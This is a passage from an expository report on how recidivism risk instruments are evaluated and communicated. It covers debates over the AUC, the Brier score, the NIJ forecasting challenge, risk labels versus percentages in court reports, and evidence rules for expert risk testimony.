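Researchers have long known about crossing curves, but Hand thought he had found a deeper fault in the AUC. For any view of how bad false positives and false negatives are, an instrument has a best cut-off, which still produces some loss. An analyst who does not know which view will apply can average the losses over many views, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Hand proved that the AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but the weights depend on the distribution of the instrument's scores, so they differ from one instrument to the next.

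The forecasts from the two-prisons example illustrate this if they instead come from two instruments applied to the same 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend. The "wide" instrument forecasts 10% for half of the people and 50% for the other half. The "narrow" one forecasts 25% for half and 35% for the other half. All the forecasts are correct on average. At a risk threshold of *t*, each false positive adds *t* to the loss and each false negative adds 1 − *t*, so at 10% a missed reoffender counts nine times as much as a false alarm. The table gives each instrument's total loss at its best cut-off.

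| Risk threshold | Wide instrument | Narrow instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 70 |
| 25% | 100 | 175 |
| 35% | 120 | 195 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |

When forecasts are calibrated, Hand's weights fall on the thresholds that equal the instrument's own forecasts. The wide instrument's average loss is therefore (70 + 150) / 2 = 110, and the narrow instrument's is (175 + 195) / 2 = 185. Dividing each loss by 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 420 and subtracting the result from 1 gives AUCs of 0.74 and 0.56, the same as from counting pairs.

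The two instruments are equally good at thresholds of 10% and 50%, but the wide one is far better at 25% and 35%. The size of its advantage depends on which thresholds matter, and the AUC uses one pair of thresholds for the wide instrument and another for the narrow one. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. He argues that the relative seriousness of errors depends on the problem and cannot change with the instrument.

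The AUC is still higher for the right instrument here, because the wide one is never worse. Hand's objection matters in practice when the curves cross, since the choice of weights can then determine which instrument scores higher.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every instrument. In its 2009 form, the default weights are highest at a threshold of 50% and fall evenly on both sides. These weights suit violence risk badly, because about 84% of the weight is on thresholds above 25%, where the best use of the VRAG in the British data is to flag nobody. Hand wanted researchers who have a view about how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative to use their own weights, and to report the default version as well so that others can compare results.

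### A reply that drops the best cut-off

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's mathematics but not his conclusion. They point out that his result assumes users always choose the best cut-off for their costs. They consider this assumption far too optimistic, because many users have never seen an ROC curve, and the best cut-off in one sample may be a poor one in the next, as the British results for the VRAG showed.

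Their version separates the two choices. First, draw a risk threshold at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Then draw a person at random and use that person's score as the cut-off, whatever the threshold was. The expected loss falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the procedure is the same for every instrument. When the two errors are weighted so that the base rate drops out, the formula is:

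Expected loss = (1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4

A perfect ranking still has an expected loss of 0.25, because many of the randomly chosen cut-offs are bad. The expected loss is 0.50 for a random ranking and about 0.37 for the VRAG, which has an AUC of 0.77.

This answers the charge of incoherence. The AUC can be read as an average loss that treats all instruments alike, so Hand's reading is not the only one possible. But the new reading describes users who choose a cut-off without considering the consequences of errors, which a parole board ought to consider. The result therefore does not show that the AUC measures how good an agency's decisions will be.

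Hand's criticism does not apply to the AUC in its everyday meaning, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Flach and colleagues call that meaning "undoubtedly model-independent", and Hand himself describes it as natural and intuitive. The dispute is about treating a measure of ranking as a measure of decisions. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later drew on this work to recommend deciding how users will set the cut-off, given what they know about costs, and comparing expected losses on that basis.

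### Who chooses when an agency reports an AUC

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who work at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, make the more political complaint that choosing a model by its AUC makes decisions that belong to policymakers look technical. Developers typically choose the model this way and set the cut-offs afterwards, so any public argument about the cut-offs takes the model for granted.

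Their main case is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses in federal prisons. It places each prisoner in one of four risk levels, and the level affects whether he can earn credits towards earlier release. The 2019 development report used the AUC as its primary measure and described PATTERN as "15% more predictive" than other instruments because its AUCs were about 15% higher than their average. A 2020 report described the tool as racially neutral because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. Meanwhile, the Department repeatedly moved the boundaries between the levels, once partly to reduce racial disparities.

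The changing cut-offs are the best evidence in the article. Each change can alter who is eligible for earlier release but does not change the AUC of the underlying score. The Department conceded that the AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the "high risk" level. Of the men in the development data whom the current version would have rated high risk for violence, only 35% were later rearrested or returned to custody.

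A simpler reason the "15%" is meaningless is that a percentage difference between two AUCs depends on the baseline. An AUC of 0.78 is about 15% higher than one of 0.68 when both are measured from zero. Measured from 0.50, the AUC expected by chance, the difference is more than 50% (0.28 against 0.18).

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues find similar practices elsewhere. Developers of child welfare tools in Los Angeles County and in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used the AUC to choose models and to compare racial groups. In Allegheny County the AUC was 0.74 for black children and 0.77 for other children, and the developers inferred that the tool predicted outcomes slightly better for children who were not black. Wisconsin schools use an early warning system that predicts dropout well by the AUC and other measures, but researchers found that it had no effect on graduation rates.

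The article recommends that developers study where a tool will be used, treat cut-offs and performance measures as policy choices, and involve the people whom errors would affect. Agencies should evaluate tools regularly, and the evaluations should reflect the cut-offs in actual use and the consequences of errors. The article does not ask agencies to ban the AUC.

### Is the AUC to blame?

In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues reply that many of these problems are real but that the AUC did not cause them. They study prediction in education, and two of them have helped build systems that predict school dropout.

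Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues devote much of their technical argument to cases where a model has the higher AUC but the lower classification accuracy, and they count these cases against the AUC. Baker and colleagues first object that accuracy is a poor standard of comparison. The VRAG's results support this objection, because it was less accurate than a forecast that no one would be violent. Ranking models differently from accuracy is therefore not much of a fault in the AUC.

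A related inference, from AUC to error rate, is invalid. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a formula that links AUC, base rate and error rate, and conclude that PATTERN's violence score, with an AUC of about 0.77 and a base rate of 15%, would typically misclassify about 7.5% of people. The formula assumes that all possible misclassifications are equally likely, which is not true of real instruments. For an AUC of 0.76 and a base rate of 10%, their table gives an error rate of 5%. The VRAG had a similar AUC among the British patients, whose base rate was even lower, but every cut-off misclassified at least 7.7% of them, and the cut-off at category 7 misclassified 17%. If anything, the 7.5% figure underestimates PATTERN's error rate.

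Baker and colleagues also reject the claim that the AUC works poorly for rare outcomes. They accept that its confidence interval widens when one group is small, but reply that other measures are affected more. In one study they cite, changing the balance between the groups greatly changed accuracy and kappa but not the AUC, even though performance was identical. This is a fair answer, provided researchers report the interval. With only 26 violent men, the interval for the VRAG's AUC runs from 0.68 to 0.85, so the instrument could be mediocre or good.

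They go too far when they add that there is no simple formula for a confidence interval around accuracy. At a fixed cut-off, accuracy is a proportion, so the textbook formula for a proportion applies. For the VRAG at category 7, accuracy is 83%, with an interval from about 79% to 87%.

Their complaint about citations is weaker still. They write that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues credit Marnie Rice and Grant Harris with recommending a minimum AUC, and that Rice and Harris's paper contains no such advice. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues were describing a government report that cited Rice and Harris for calling 0.70 a strong fit, so if anyone misread the paper, it was whoever wrote that report.

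Most of the complaints would apply to any measure. Schools may not train teachers to use a warning system, or may follow up its warnings with help that doesn't work, and a different statistic would fix neither problem. Most common measures also don't penalise differences between racial groups. The Wisconsin example is therefore not evidence against the AUC.

The complaint about hidden cut-offs remains, because researchers can report the AUC without stating a cut-off or threshold that readers could dispute, as they must for sensitivity, PPV and net benefit. Baker and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say that for one specific cut-off it is "perhaps more natural" to measure performance there. They add that an agency may have several interventions with different costs, and that performance near a cut-off also matters because new data never quite match the old. They suggest the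 partial AUC, which covers only a chosen stretch of the ROC curve. They also point out that choosing one model requires a single number to rank models by, since several measures will often disagree.

They compare the AUC to broccoli, which is healthy but should not be anyone's whole diet. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues concede that the right measures "may or may not include AUC", so the two sides are closer on what evaluators should do than their papers' titles suggest.

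### Averaging over plausible thresholds

An evaluator who does not know the exact threshold can still say what range it is likely to fall in. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) base their approach on this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They ask whether the agency can decide each case separately or has a fixed number of places to fill, and whether the evaluator knows the threshold, or the number of places, in advance.

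| | Known in advance | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Each case decided separately | Net benefit | Brier score or log loss |
| Fixed number of places | Share of those selected who have the outcome | AUC |

(Log loss resembles the Brier score but punishes confident mistakes more heavily.)

The AUC suits an agency that will rank people and take them from the top until it runs out of places. Hand gives a formula for this case. If every number of places from 0 to 364 were equally likely, an agency using the VRAG would on average select 75% of the violent British patients, compared with 50% for a random draw. But real programmes rarely have room for most of the people they assess, so even here the AUC averages over many numbers of places that they rarely have. With 60 places, the agency would select 46% of the violent patients.

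Flores and colleagues think the Brier score suits most decisions, because people decide cases one at a time and disagree about the threshold. It suits them because it too averages losses over risk thresholds, giving every threshold from 0 to 100% equal weight for every instrument. For the wide instrument above, the average loss per person is 0.085 and the Brier score is exactly twice that, 0.17. For the narrow one, the average loss is 0.104 and the Brier score is 0.208. Hand's objection does not apply to the Brier score, because the weights are the same for both instruments.

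Another objection, made in 2017 by the medical statisticians Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, is that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. For the VRAG, three-quarters of the weight is on thresholds above 25%. Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to a stated range. For a range of 5% to 20%, the evaluator raises every forecast below 5% to 5%, lowers every forecast above 20% to 20%, and calculates the Brier score from the altered forecasts. A correction then ensures that perfect forecasts score zero. The alteration is harmless because a hospital with a threshold in that range would make the same decision about a man with a 30% risk as about a man with a 60% risk.

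They tested this on models that forecast breast cancer. American guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before a doctor offers the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. One of four models had been adjusted to concentrate on risks of about 2%. Over all thresholds it was clearly the worst, with a Brier score of 0.042 against 0.026 for each of the others. Within the disputed range it was the best, with a loss about 18% lower. The AUCs, between 0.57 and 0.61, did not reflect this. This is only one data set, but it shows that which model performs best can depend on the range of thresholds used.

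Few researchers in machine learning work this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, and the AUC was the next most common measure. At the third, on health, the AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure. The language model may have misread some papers, and none of the conferences specialises in forensic psychology. Flores and colleagues also released a free Python package, briertools, to make the alternative easier. It calculates the restricted scores, plots the loss at each threshold, and shows how much of the loss comes from poor calibration and how much from poor discrimination.

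For recidivism, the main obstacle is that the method requires probabilities. A VRAG total of 4 is not a probability, so an evaluator would first have to attach a rate to each score, and published rates have often been wrong when applied in new places. Someone must also choose the range, but if the report states it, for example as "5% to 20%", a defendant's lawyer can question the choice.

### What the medical guidance recommends

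The most thorough recent guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), by Van Calster and colleagues, who include several leading developers of methods for testing medical forecasts. It judges 32 measures by two standards. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities scores better than the correct one. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly weigh the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both standards and 14 meet one. The F1 score, a popular combination of PPV and sensitivity, meets neither.

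The AUC passes, and Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds" for calling it misleading when the outcome is rare, since it is meant to measure discrimination, not the consequences of errors. They say that, for the same reason, no AUC value can show that a model is useful. The first point supports Baker and colleagues on rare outcomes, and the second supports Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on what agencies may conclude from a high AUC.

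Classification measures such as accuracy are worse, because they are improper at every threshold except 50% or, for some of them, the base rate. Suppose a hospital acts at a risk of 10% and a man's true risk is 20%. A forecast of 20% puts him in the high group, which will count as an error four times out of five. A false forecast of 5% would put him in the low group and improve the hospital's accuracy, even though his true risk is above the threshold for acting. The same thing happened with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A new sample had 23% more cancers than the model had forecast. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the AUC stayed the same and the Brier score improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse.

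They also reject the partial AUC that Baker and colleagues suggest. A researcher might, for example, restrict the curve to sensitivities above 80% because missing more than a fifth of cancers seems unacceptable. But the risk threshold that produces a sensitivity of 80% varies with the base rate and the specificity, so the restriction doesn't reflect a fixed view of how serious each kind of error is.

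Van Calster and colleagues recommend four things as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the forecast probabilities for people with and without the outcome. Researchers may add sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV as descriptive measures. The guidance is for medicine, where a false positive usually means an unnecessary treatment rather than a longer detention, but the reasoning doesn't depend on this difference. An evaluator who followed it for a recidivism instrument would still report the AUC but would also have to specify thresholds.

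### The Recidivism Forecasting Challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a competition that used two measures, only one of which depended on a cut-off. *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge* (Mohler and Porter, 2021) analyses the competition. The data covered 18,028 people whom Georgia had released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. Entrants forecast each person's probability of reoffending within one, two and three years, and in most categories the lowest Brier score, which needs no cut-off, won.

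A second set of categories rewarded fairness between black and white parolees:

Fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference in false-positive rates)

A false-positive rate needs a cut-off, and NIJ set it at a probability of 0.5. Only 29.8% of the parolees reoffended in the first year, so few forecasts reached 0.5. Mohler and Porter saw that an entrant could lower every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. Nobody would then count as a predicted reoffender, so both false-positive rates, and the difference between them, would be zero.

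The trick barely worsens the Brier score. If a man's true risk is 60%, lowering his forecast to 0.4999 raises his expected contribution to the score from 0.24 to 0.25. Mohler and Porter tested the trick against several more sophisticated methods, building the models on half of the data and testing them on the other half. The Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.192 or 0.193. The fairness scores ran from 0.787 to 0.808, and capping the forecasts at 0.4999 did at least as well as any other method. The lowest fairness score corresponds to a gap of only about 2.5 percentage points between the false-positive rates. Closing that gap raises the fairness score by about twenty times the difference in Brier score between the best and worst models.

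An even simpler entry would give everyone the same forecast of 29.8%. It would have a Brier score of 0.209 and no false positives, so its fairness score would be 0.791. That beats the weakest of the real models, even though the forecast would not help a parole officer tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

Mohler and Porter used the trick in their entry for women and placed first, third and second in the three rounds. They did not use it in their entry for men and never reached the top five. Wheeler (2022), a member of another winning team, writes in the blog post *New paper* that his team also used the trick: "Essentially we biased results to say no one was high risk". *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022), the team's account, reports that the team also placed highly on the Brier score, so its members were capable forecasters responding to the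 rules.

The cut-off of 0.5 was public from the start, unlike the cut-offs that an AUC leaves unstated, but that did not make it suitable. It treats a false positive and a missed reoffender as equally bad, and Mohler and Porter note that a useful forecast has to place some people above the cut-off so that an agency can offer them more support. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.3, close to the base rate, many more people were near it, so the methods designed for fairness differed more from the ordinary ones.

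Wheeler suggests in *Learning a fair loss function in pytorch* that adding a penalty for unfairness would probably make more sense than multiplying by a penalty. That would let the organisers state how much a given gap should count. But entrants could still have removed the gap by keeping every forecast below 0.5.

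## Categories or probabilities in reports to courts

An evaluator can explain the result of a risk assessment to a judge or jury by naming a category, such as "high risk", or by giving a rate, such as "18% of men with similar scores had a violent reconviction within two years". The wording can influence decisions about bail, sentencing, parole and civil commitment, in which a court detains someone, sometimes after a prison sentence, because of the danger he poses.

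### The case against labels

In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich (2018) argues that evaluators should stop reporting categories. There is no consensus on how much risk counts as "high risk", and studies indicate that sorting a graded estimate into categories does not make it better at predicting reoffending. This is unsurprising, because a category calculated from a score cannot contain information that the score lacks.

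Like Harrell, Scurich objects that a label hides a value judgement about the costs of errors, and he thinks an evaluator who makes that judgement takes over the jury's job. If an evaluator called the British patients "high risk" from VRAG category 7 upwards, and meant that a court should act on the label, the label would suit only a juror whose cost ratio was between 4.5 and 7.9 to 1. A juror who would put the ratio at 2 or at 20 could not tell from the words "high risk" that they disagreed with the evaluator.

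Scurich considers labels such as "high risk" no different in principle from yes-or-no predictions of dangerousness, which his field has denounced. If he means that they lose as much information, he goes too far, since three well-placed VRAG bands keep most of the ranking. His comparison is more convincing as an objection to evaluators making the juror's decision, because a juror can easily hear "high risk" as advice to detain. This problem is smaller if the evaluator prints the recidivism rate beside the label, because the juror can then accept the rate and ignore the label.

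Scurich acknowledges that judges and practitioners prefer categories, and that the two most commonly used forensic instruments, the HCR-20 and Static-99, require them. Preference alone is a weak argument for categories, since people may like a format they misunderstand. A better argument is that an instrument's ranking often remains accurate in a new place when its rates do not. The rate of sexual reoffending at a given Static-99 score has varied more than twofold between samples, so an evaluator may be right to call a man's risk "above average" but wrong to put it at 17%. However, this argument supports words about rank, such as "above average" or "in the top tenth", rather than "high risk", which sounds like a statement about how dangerous someone is. Evaluators need a rate to justify that kind of statement.

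### How the HCR-20 produces a category

The HCR-20 (short for Historical, Clinical and Risk Management) has no numerical cut-off for "high risk". The evaluator works through 20 factors, which cover the person's history, his present mental state and how he could be managed in future. It does not assign weights to the factors. The American law professor Christopher Slobogin explains in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (2025) that evaluators decide for themselves how the factors combine, whether the risk is low, medium or high, and what those words mean.

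Two men with the same factors can therefore get different ratings. One evaluator might call a man high risk mainly because he has recently threatened a former partner, while another might treat the threat as one factor among many. But Slobogin thinks these flexible methods are much better than purely statistical ones at showing whether treatment or supervision could reduce someone's risk, because they focus more on factors that can change.

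Scurich's point about sorting a graded estimate hardly applies here, since the evaluator never calculates such an estimate. The evaluator's judgement could in principle add information that a total of the 20 factors would miss. But Scurich's complaint that "high risk" has no agreed meaning applies more strongly, because the court has no underlying score to consult.

### Five standard levels

One response is to standardise the categories. Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017), in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, proposed a common scheme, which the Council of State Governments Justice Center in the United States published. Each level combines an expected rate of reoffending with a description of the person's "criminogenic needs", meaning problems that contribute to offending, such as drug misuse. Hogan and Olver (2021), in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for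 Risk Communication*, give the definitions and the Static-99R scores that its developers later assigned to each level:

| Level | Expected reoffending within two years | Criminogenic needs | Static-99R score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | Generally law-abiding outlook | −3 or −2 |
| II | 5% to 30% | One or two | −1 or 0 |
| III | 30% to 49% | Several | 1 to 3 |
| IV | 50% to 84% | Many and severe | 4 or 5 (IVa), 6 or more (IVb) |
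| V | 85% or more | Most of the major ones, long-standing | None |

The rates in the second column do not apply to Static-99R. Sexual reoffending is so uncommon that the tool's developers could find no group who were virtually certain to reoffend, so they left out Level V and divided Level IV. They centred Level III on the median score and made it wide enough to include about half of the men.

The same level can therefore correspond to very different rates of reoffending. A man from a routine sample who scores 2 on the Static-99R is in Level III, with a predicted sexual reoffending rate of 4.6% over five years. In the original scheme, Level III means a rate of at least 30% over two years. A judge who had learned the levels from an instrument for general offending could overestimate this man's risk of a sexual offence more than sixfold.

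Hogan and Olver tested whether two instruments for sexual offending, Static-99R and the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version, would assign men the same level. The second has 24 items, 17 of them about things that can change. In data on 1,404 men from prison treatment programmes in Canada and New Zealand, the instruments gave the same level in just over a third of cases. Men in the same Static-99R level also varied widely in their needs, so the scheme's descriptions did not fit many of them. The instruments measure partly different things, which made agreement harder, but the scheme is meant to give a level the same meaning whichever instrument produced it.

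Changing to the new levels can also affect people whose scores stay the same. Hogan and Olver describe a study of an outpatient programme in which 45% of the men moved from the lowest of five older categories to Level III. Probation officers had referred many of them for advice on whether to require treatment or impose more restrictions.

The scheme is in official use despite these problems. The State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) describes people in Level V as virtually certain to reoffend, gives an average rate of 90%, and directs officers to monitor them weekly. Printing the rate beside the level at least shows readers what the level is supposed to mean.

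### How judges and jurors interpret labels and figures

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, tested how people in juvenile courts understand the usual risk labels. Of the 309 participants, from 26 American states, about 79% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. Everyone read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Black or white and whether his risk was described as low, moderate, high or very high, then asked participants for the percentage chance that he would commit another crime within a year.

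| Michael's risk label | Average estimate | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0% | 50% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5% | 80% |
| High | 51% | 0% | 81% |
| Very high | 55% | 30% | 91% |

The average estimate rises with the label, so the participants understood the order of the labels. But they disagreed so much about the size of the risk that an estimate of 40% would fall within the range for every label.

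Participants then learned that Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation. They said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend this to a judge. The label had no significant direct effect on their answers, but their own estimates of his risk had a significant effect. Participants who estimated his risk 10 percentage points higher gave a likelihood of placement about 2 points higher. This is a small effect, and few participants favoured placement (the average likelihood was 10.5%). The differences in interpretation could matter more or less in a real court with a more serious violation.

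McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 people who failed at least one attention check, and 123 of those got the question about Michael's risk level wrong or skipped it. Some may have been careless because the survey was online and unpaid. Thirty-three participants said their local reports gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose instruments have no such figures, which suggests that professionals can also be mistaken about their own instruments.

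Since everyone in that study received a label, it cannot show whether figures would work better. Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, compared the two in a simulated hearing on whether to commit a sexual offender. Mock jurors heard Static-99R results at one of four risk levels, expressed either in words or in numbers. Jurors were more likely to commit the man at higher risk levels only if they heard the risk in words. They generally overestimated the risk, especially when they heard a label for a higher risk. They also distinguished poorly between the four levels and seemed to reduce them to "low" and "high".

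Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes a similar earlier finding by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues. Jurors rated a man with a high score as riskier than a man with a low score only when the report gave a category.

These results are the best evidence for labels, because testimony is of little use if jurors respond the same way to every level of risk. But they do not show that labels lead to better verdicts. Jurors may have responded to "high risk" because they took it as a recommendation, which worries Scurich. Judging which mock jurors committed the right men also requires first deciding how much risk justifies commitment.

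Jurors also overestimate risk when they hear figures, though perhaps by less than when they hear a category. In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), 103 former jurors heard expert testimony about a defendant's risk of violence. They rated the risk lower when the testimony gave numbers than when it gave an ordered category or advice on managing the risk. In a second study, 199 people, mostly undergraduates, still overestimated the risk whichever explanation of the numbers they received.

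One reason may be what people believe before they hear any evidence. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* reports that 75% to 80% of laypeople believe sexual offenders will reoffend, whereas a meta-analysis found a sexual reoffending rate of about 11.5%. A juror who starts with that belief may discount an accurate figure of 10% as too low. *Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026) reports that laypeople and experts both estimate risk better when they know how common reoffending is. An evaluator could therefore give the overall rate before the rate for the defendant's score.

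Risk information may also affect judgments to which it is irrelevant. In *Justice at Risk?* (2025), participants who read that a defendant was at low risk of reoffending found his claim of innocence more credible than participants who read that he was at high risk or who had no risk information. The information had no significant effect on verdicts among Dutch students or Flemish laypeople, but the experiments were too small to rule out an effect. Among the students, the odds of a guilty verdict with high-risk information could have been anywhere from about half to nearly twice the odds without it.

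### Whether a probability can apply to one person

Some evaluators avoid percentages because they doubt that group statistics can give a meaningful probability for an individual. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that the margins of error for individuals are so wide that estimates from instruments such as the VRAG are "virtually meaningless". Many psychologists and psychiatrists found this persuasive. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, notes that DeClue and Zavodny, writing about the Static-99R, advised evaluators not to report estimates of individual risk for this reason.

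Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated the argument with a card game. A dealer takes one card from an ordinary pack, and the player wins unless it is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 games, the player can be 95% confident of winning between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single game, they calculated an interval from 12% to 99% and concluded that the player cannot be very confident of either winning or losing.

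They obtained these intervals from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* people reoffend, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The interval narrows as *n* grows. In the VRAG developers' data, 35% of the 116 men in category 5 reoffended violently, and the formula gives an interval of 27% to 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke accepted this as the margin of error for the group. To get a margin for one man, they kept the 35% but set *n* to 1, which gives 3% to 91%.

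Setting *n* to 1 treats the 35% as if it came from following one man, when it came from following 116. One man either reoffends or does not, so no one could observe a rate of 35% in him. The interval would still be 3% to 91% if the developers had followed a million men in category 5, so it cannot measure how well anyone knows that category's rate of reoffending.

Mossman makes the same criticism of the card game. The calculation would suit a player who knew nothing about packs of cards, drew a single card and somehow learned that it was one-quarter diamond. A player who knows what is in the pack is certain that the probability is 75%. He is uncertain about the result of the next game, but he doesn't need an interval around the 75% to express that. If a ticket pays $1 for a win, a fair price is 75 cents, whether he plays once or 10,000 times.

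To show that group data can guide a single decision, Mossman imagines two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. Each jar holds an unknown mix of pennies from the Denver and Philadelphia mints, and the sisters record where each penny they draw was made. Mossman gave the jars the same numbers as the VRAG's nine categories. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister considers 17 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver. The other also knows that the share of Denver pennies changes steadily from jar to jar, so she thinks the chance is probably higher and would gladly buy at that price. Each sister has a usable probability for the next penny, although neither knows where it was made.

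Imrey and Dawid reach the same verdict by defining the terms. They define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, so a particular man's risk may differ from his group's. A confidence interval describes the precision of an estimate about a population, such as the group's average risk. It does not describe the uncertainty about whether Jones will be violent, which depends partly on chance, for example on whether someone provokes him when he is drunk and has a weapon within reach. They conclude that the arguments of Hart, Michie and Cooke "should play no role in reasoned discussions" of the risk of violent reoffending.

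Jones's own risk may still differ from the rate for his score. In Prison A, where half the people had a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, a forecast of 30% for everyone would be correct on average and wrong for each person. An evaluator who learned something relevant about Jones, for example that he had stopped drinking, might have good reason to change the estimate, but without such information 30% is the best available figure for a decision about him. Mossman, like Imrey and Dawid, leaves open whether courts should use these instruments at all. Mossman says he agrees with readers who object to confining people on principles that govern rational betting, but he considers this a moral or legal objection, not a mathematical one.

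Anyone who replaces a percentage with a category because the percentage seems too imprecise keeps all the uncertainty but hides it from the reader. An evaluator calls Jones "high risk" because men with similar scores have often reoffended. If their record were of no use to a court in assessing Jones, it could not justify the label either.

Hart, Michie and Cooke also used overlapping group intervals to argue that the VRAG's nine categories support only three distinct levels of risk: low (1 to 4), moderate (5 to 7) and high (8 and 9). But overlap is a poor test of whether two rates differ. In category 5, 35% of men reoffended, compared with 55% of the 74 men in category 7. The interval for category 7, 44% to 66%, just meets the interval for category 5. Yet if the two categories had the same true rate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Combining them as "moderate"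 would hide this difference.

A percentage can be unreliable, for example because it is based on a small sample or on rates from another country. An evaluator can address this by reporting a range and naming the sample, which gives a court more information than "high risk" does.

### How evidence rules would change the wording

Slobogin reports that courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana excluded evidence about group risk because it was not "individualized" or "particularized". He replies that the same rule would prevent experts from describing the typical symptoms of schizophrenia or the factors that affect an eyewitness's accuracy. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the main issue at trial was whether the defendant knew she was carrying drugs, and the Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify about whether most couriers know. The dissenting justices saw no real difference between this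 and testimony about Diaz herself. Slobogin disagrees because research can establish what most couriers know, whereas only Diaz could know whether she was aware of the drugs.

He would apply the ordinary rules for scientific evidence to all expert testimony about risk, including at sentencing and bail hearings, where courts often relax them. The testimony would have to address the legal question, be accurate enough, give the court information it could not work out for itself, and avoid misleading wording. Many current reports would fail the first requirement. A law on sexual predators may require a risk of predatory sexual violence, while many instruments forecast any crime or count simple assaults as violence. The VRAG gives rates for seven and ten years, which are of little use in assessing a defendant awaiting a trial that should normally begin within 100 days.

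An expert using a statistical instrument could not say that the defendant "will" reoffend, or that he is "likely to" without evidence to support the phrase. Instead, the expert would say what characteristics the defendant shares with a group, what range of percentages of that group commit a specified type of offence, within what period, and in the absence of what interventions. For a man in VRAG category 7, an expert relying on the British data might say:

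"He is in the same VRAG category as 44 men discharged from four secure hospitals. Eight of them were reconvicted of a violent offence within two years. The data are consistent with a true rate between 10% and 32% for such men."

(The interval comes from Wilson's formula with *n* = 44.) To meet Slobogin's standard, the expert would also have to say what supervision or treatment the men received and why they are a suitable comparison for this defendant. With this wording, the expert does not tell the court whether the risk is high enough to detain the defendant. Slobogin wants legislatures or courts to set that level, and the expert need not say whether he meets it. This approach answers Scurich's objection that evaluators make the court's value judgement for it.

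Slobogin proposes a stricter rule for the HCR-20. Evaluators could not mention probabilities, because any figure would be a guess. They could call a risk high, medium or low only if research ties the word to a probability or if they compare the person with an identifiable standard. Otherwise, they could only describe the conditions most likely to raise or lower the person's risk.

This would leave the judge to combine the factors unaided, and Slobogin's evidence suggests that judges would do this badly. He cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which laypeople given detailed, "noisy" case information predicted reoffending barely better than chance, while a statistical model did much better. He expects judges to have the same difficulty, since they usually face a lot of detail and rarely learn how their decisions turned out. HCR-20 evaluators could meet his condition and still use the words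 "low", "moderate" and "high" by recording what happens to the people they rate and publishing the rate of violence for each rating, so that courts know what the words have meant in practice.

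## What follows from a cut-off in law and practice

Some laws and agencies attach consequences to a fixed level of risk, so officials have to treat people on either side of it differently, even when their risks are nearly the same. In the United States, these cut-offs help determine whether a state can detain a man after his prison sentence ends and how quickly a federal prisoner earns an earlier release.

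### When the law asks whether reoffending is "likely"

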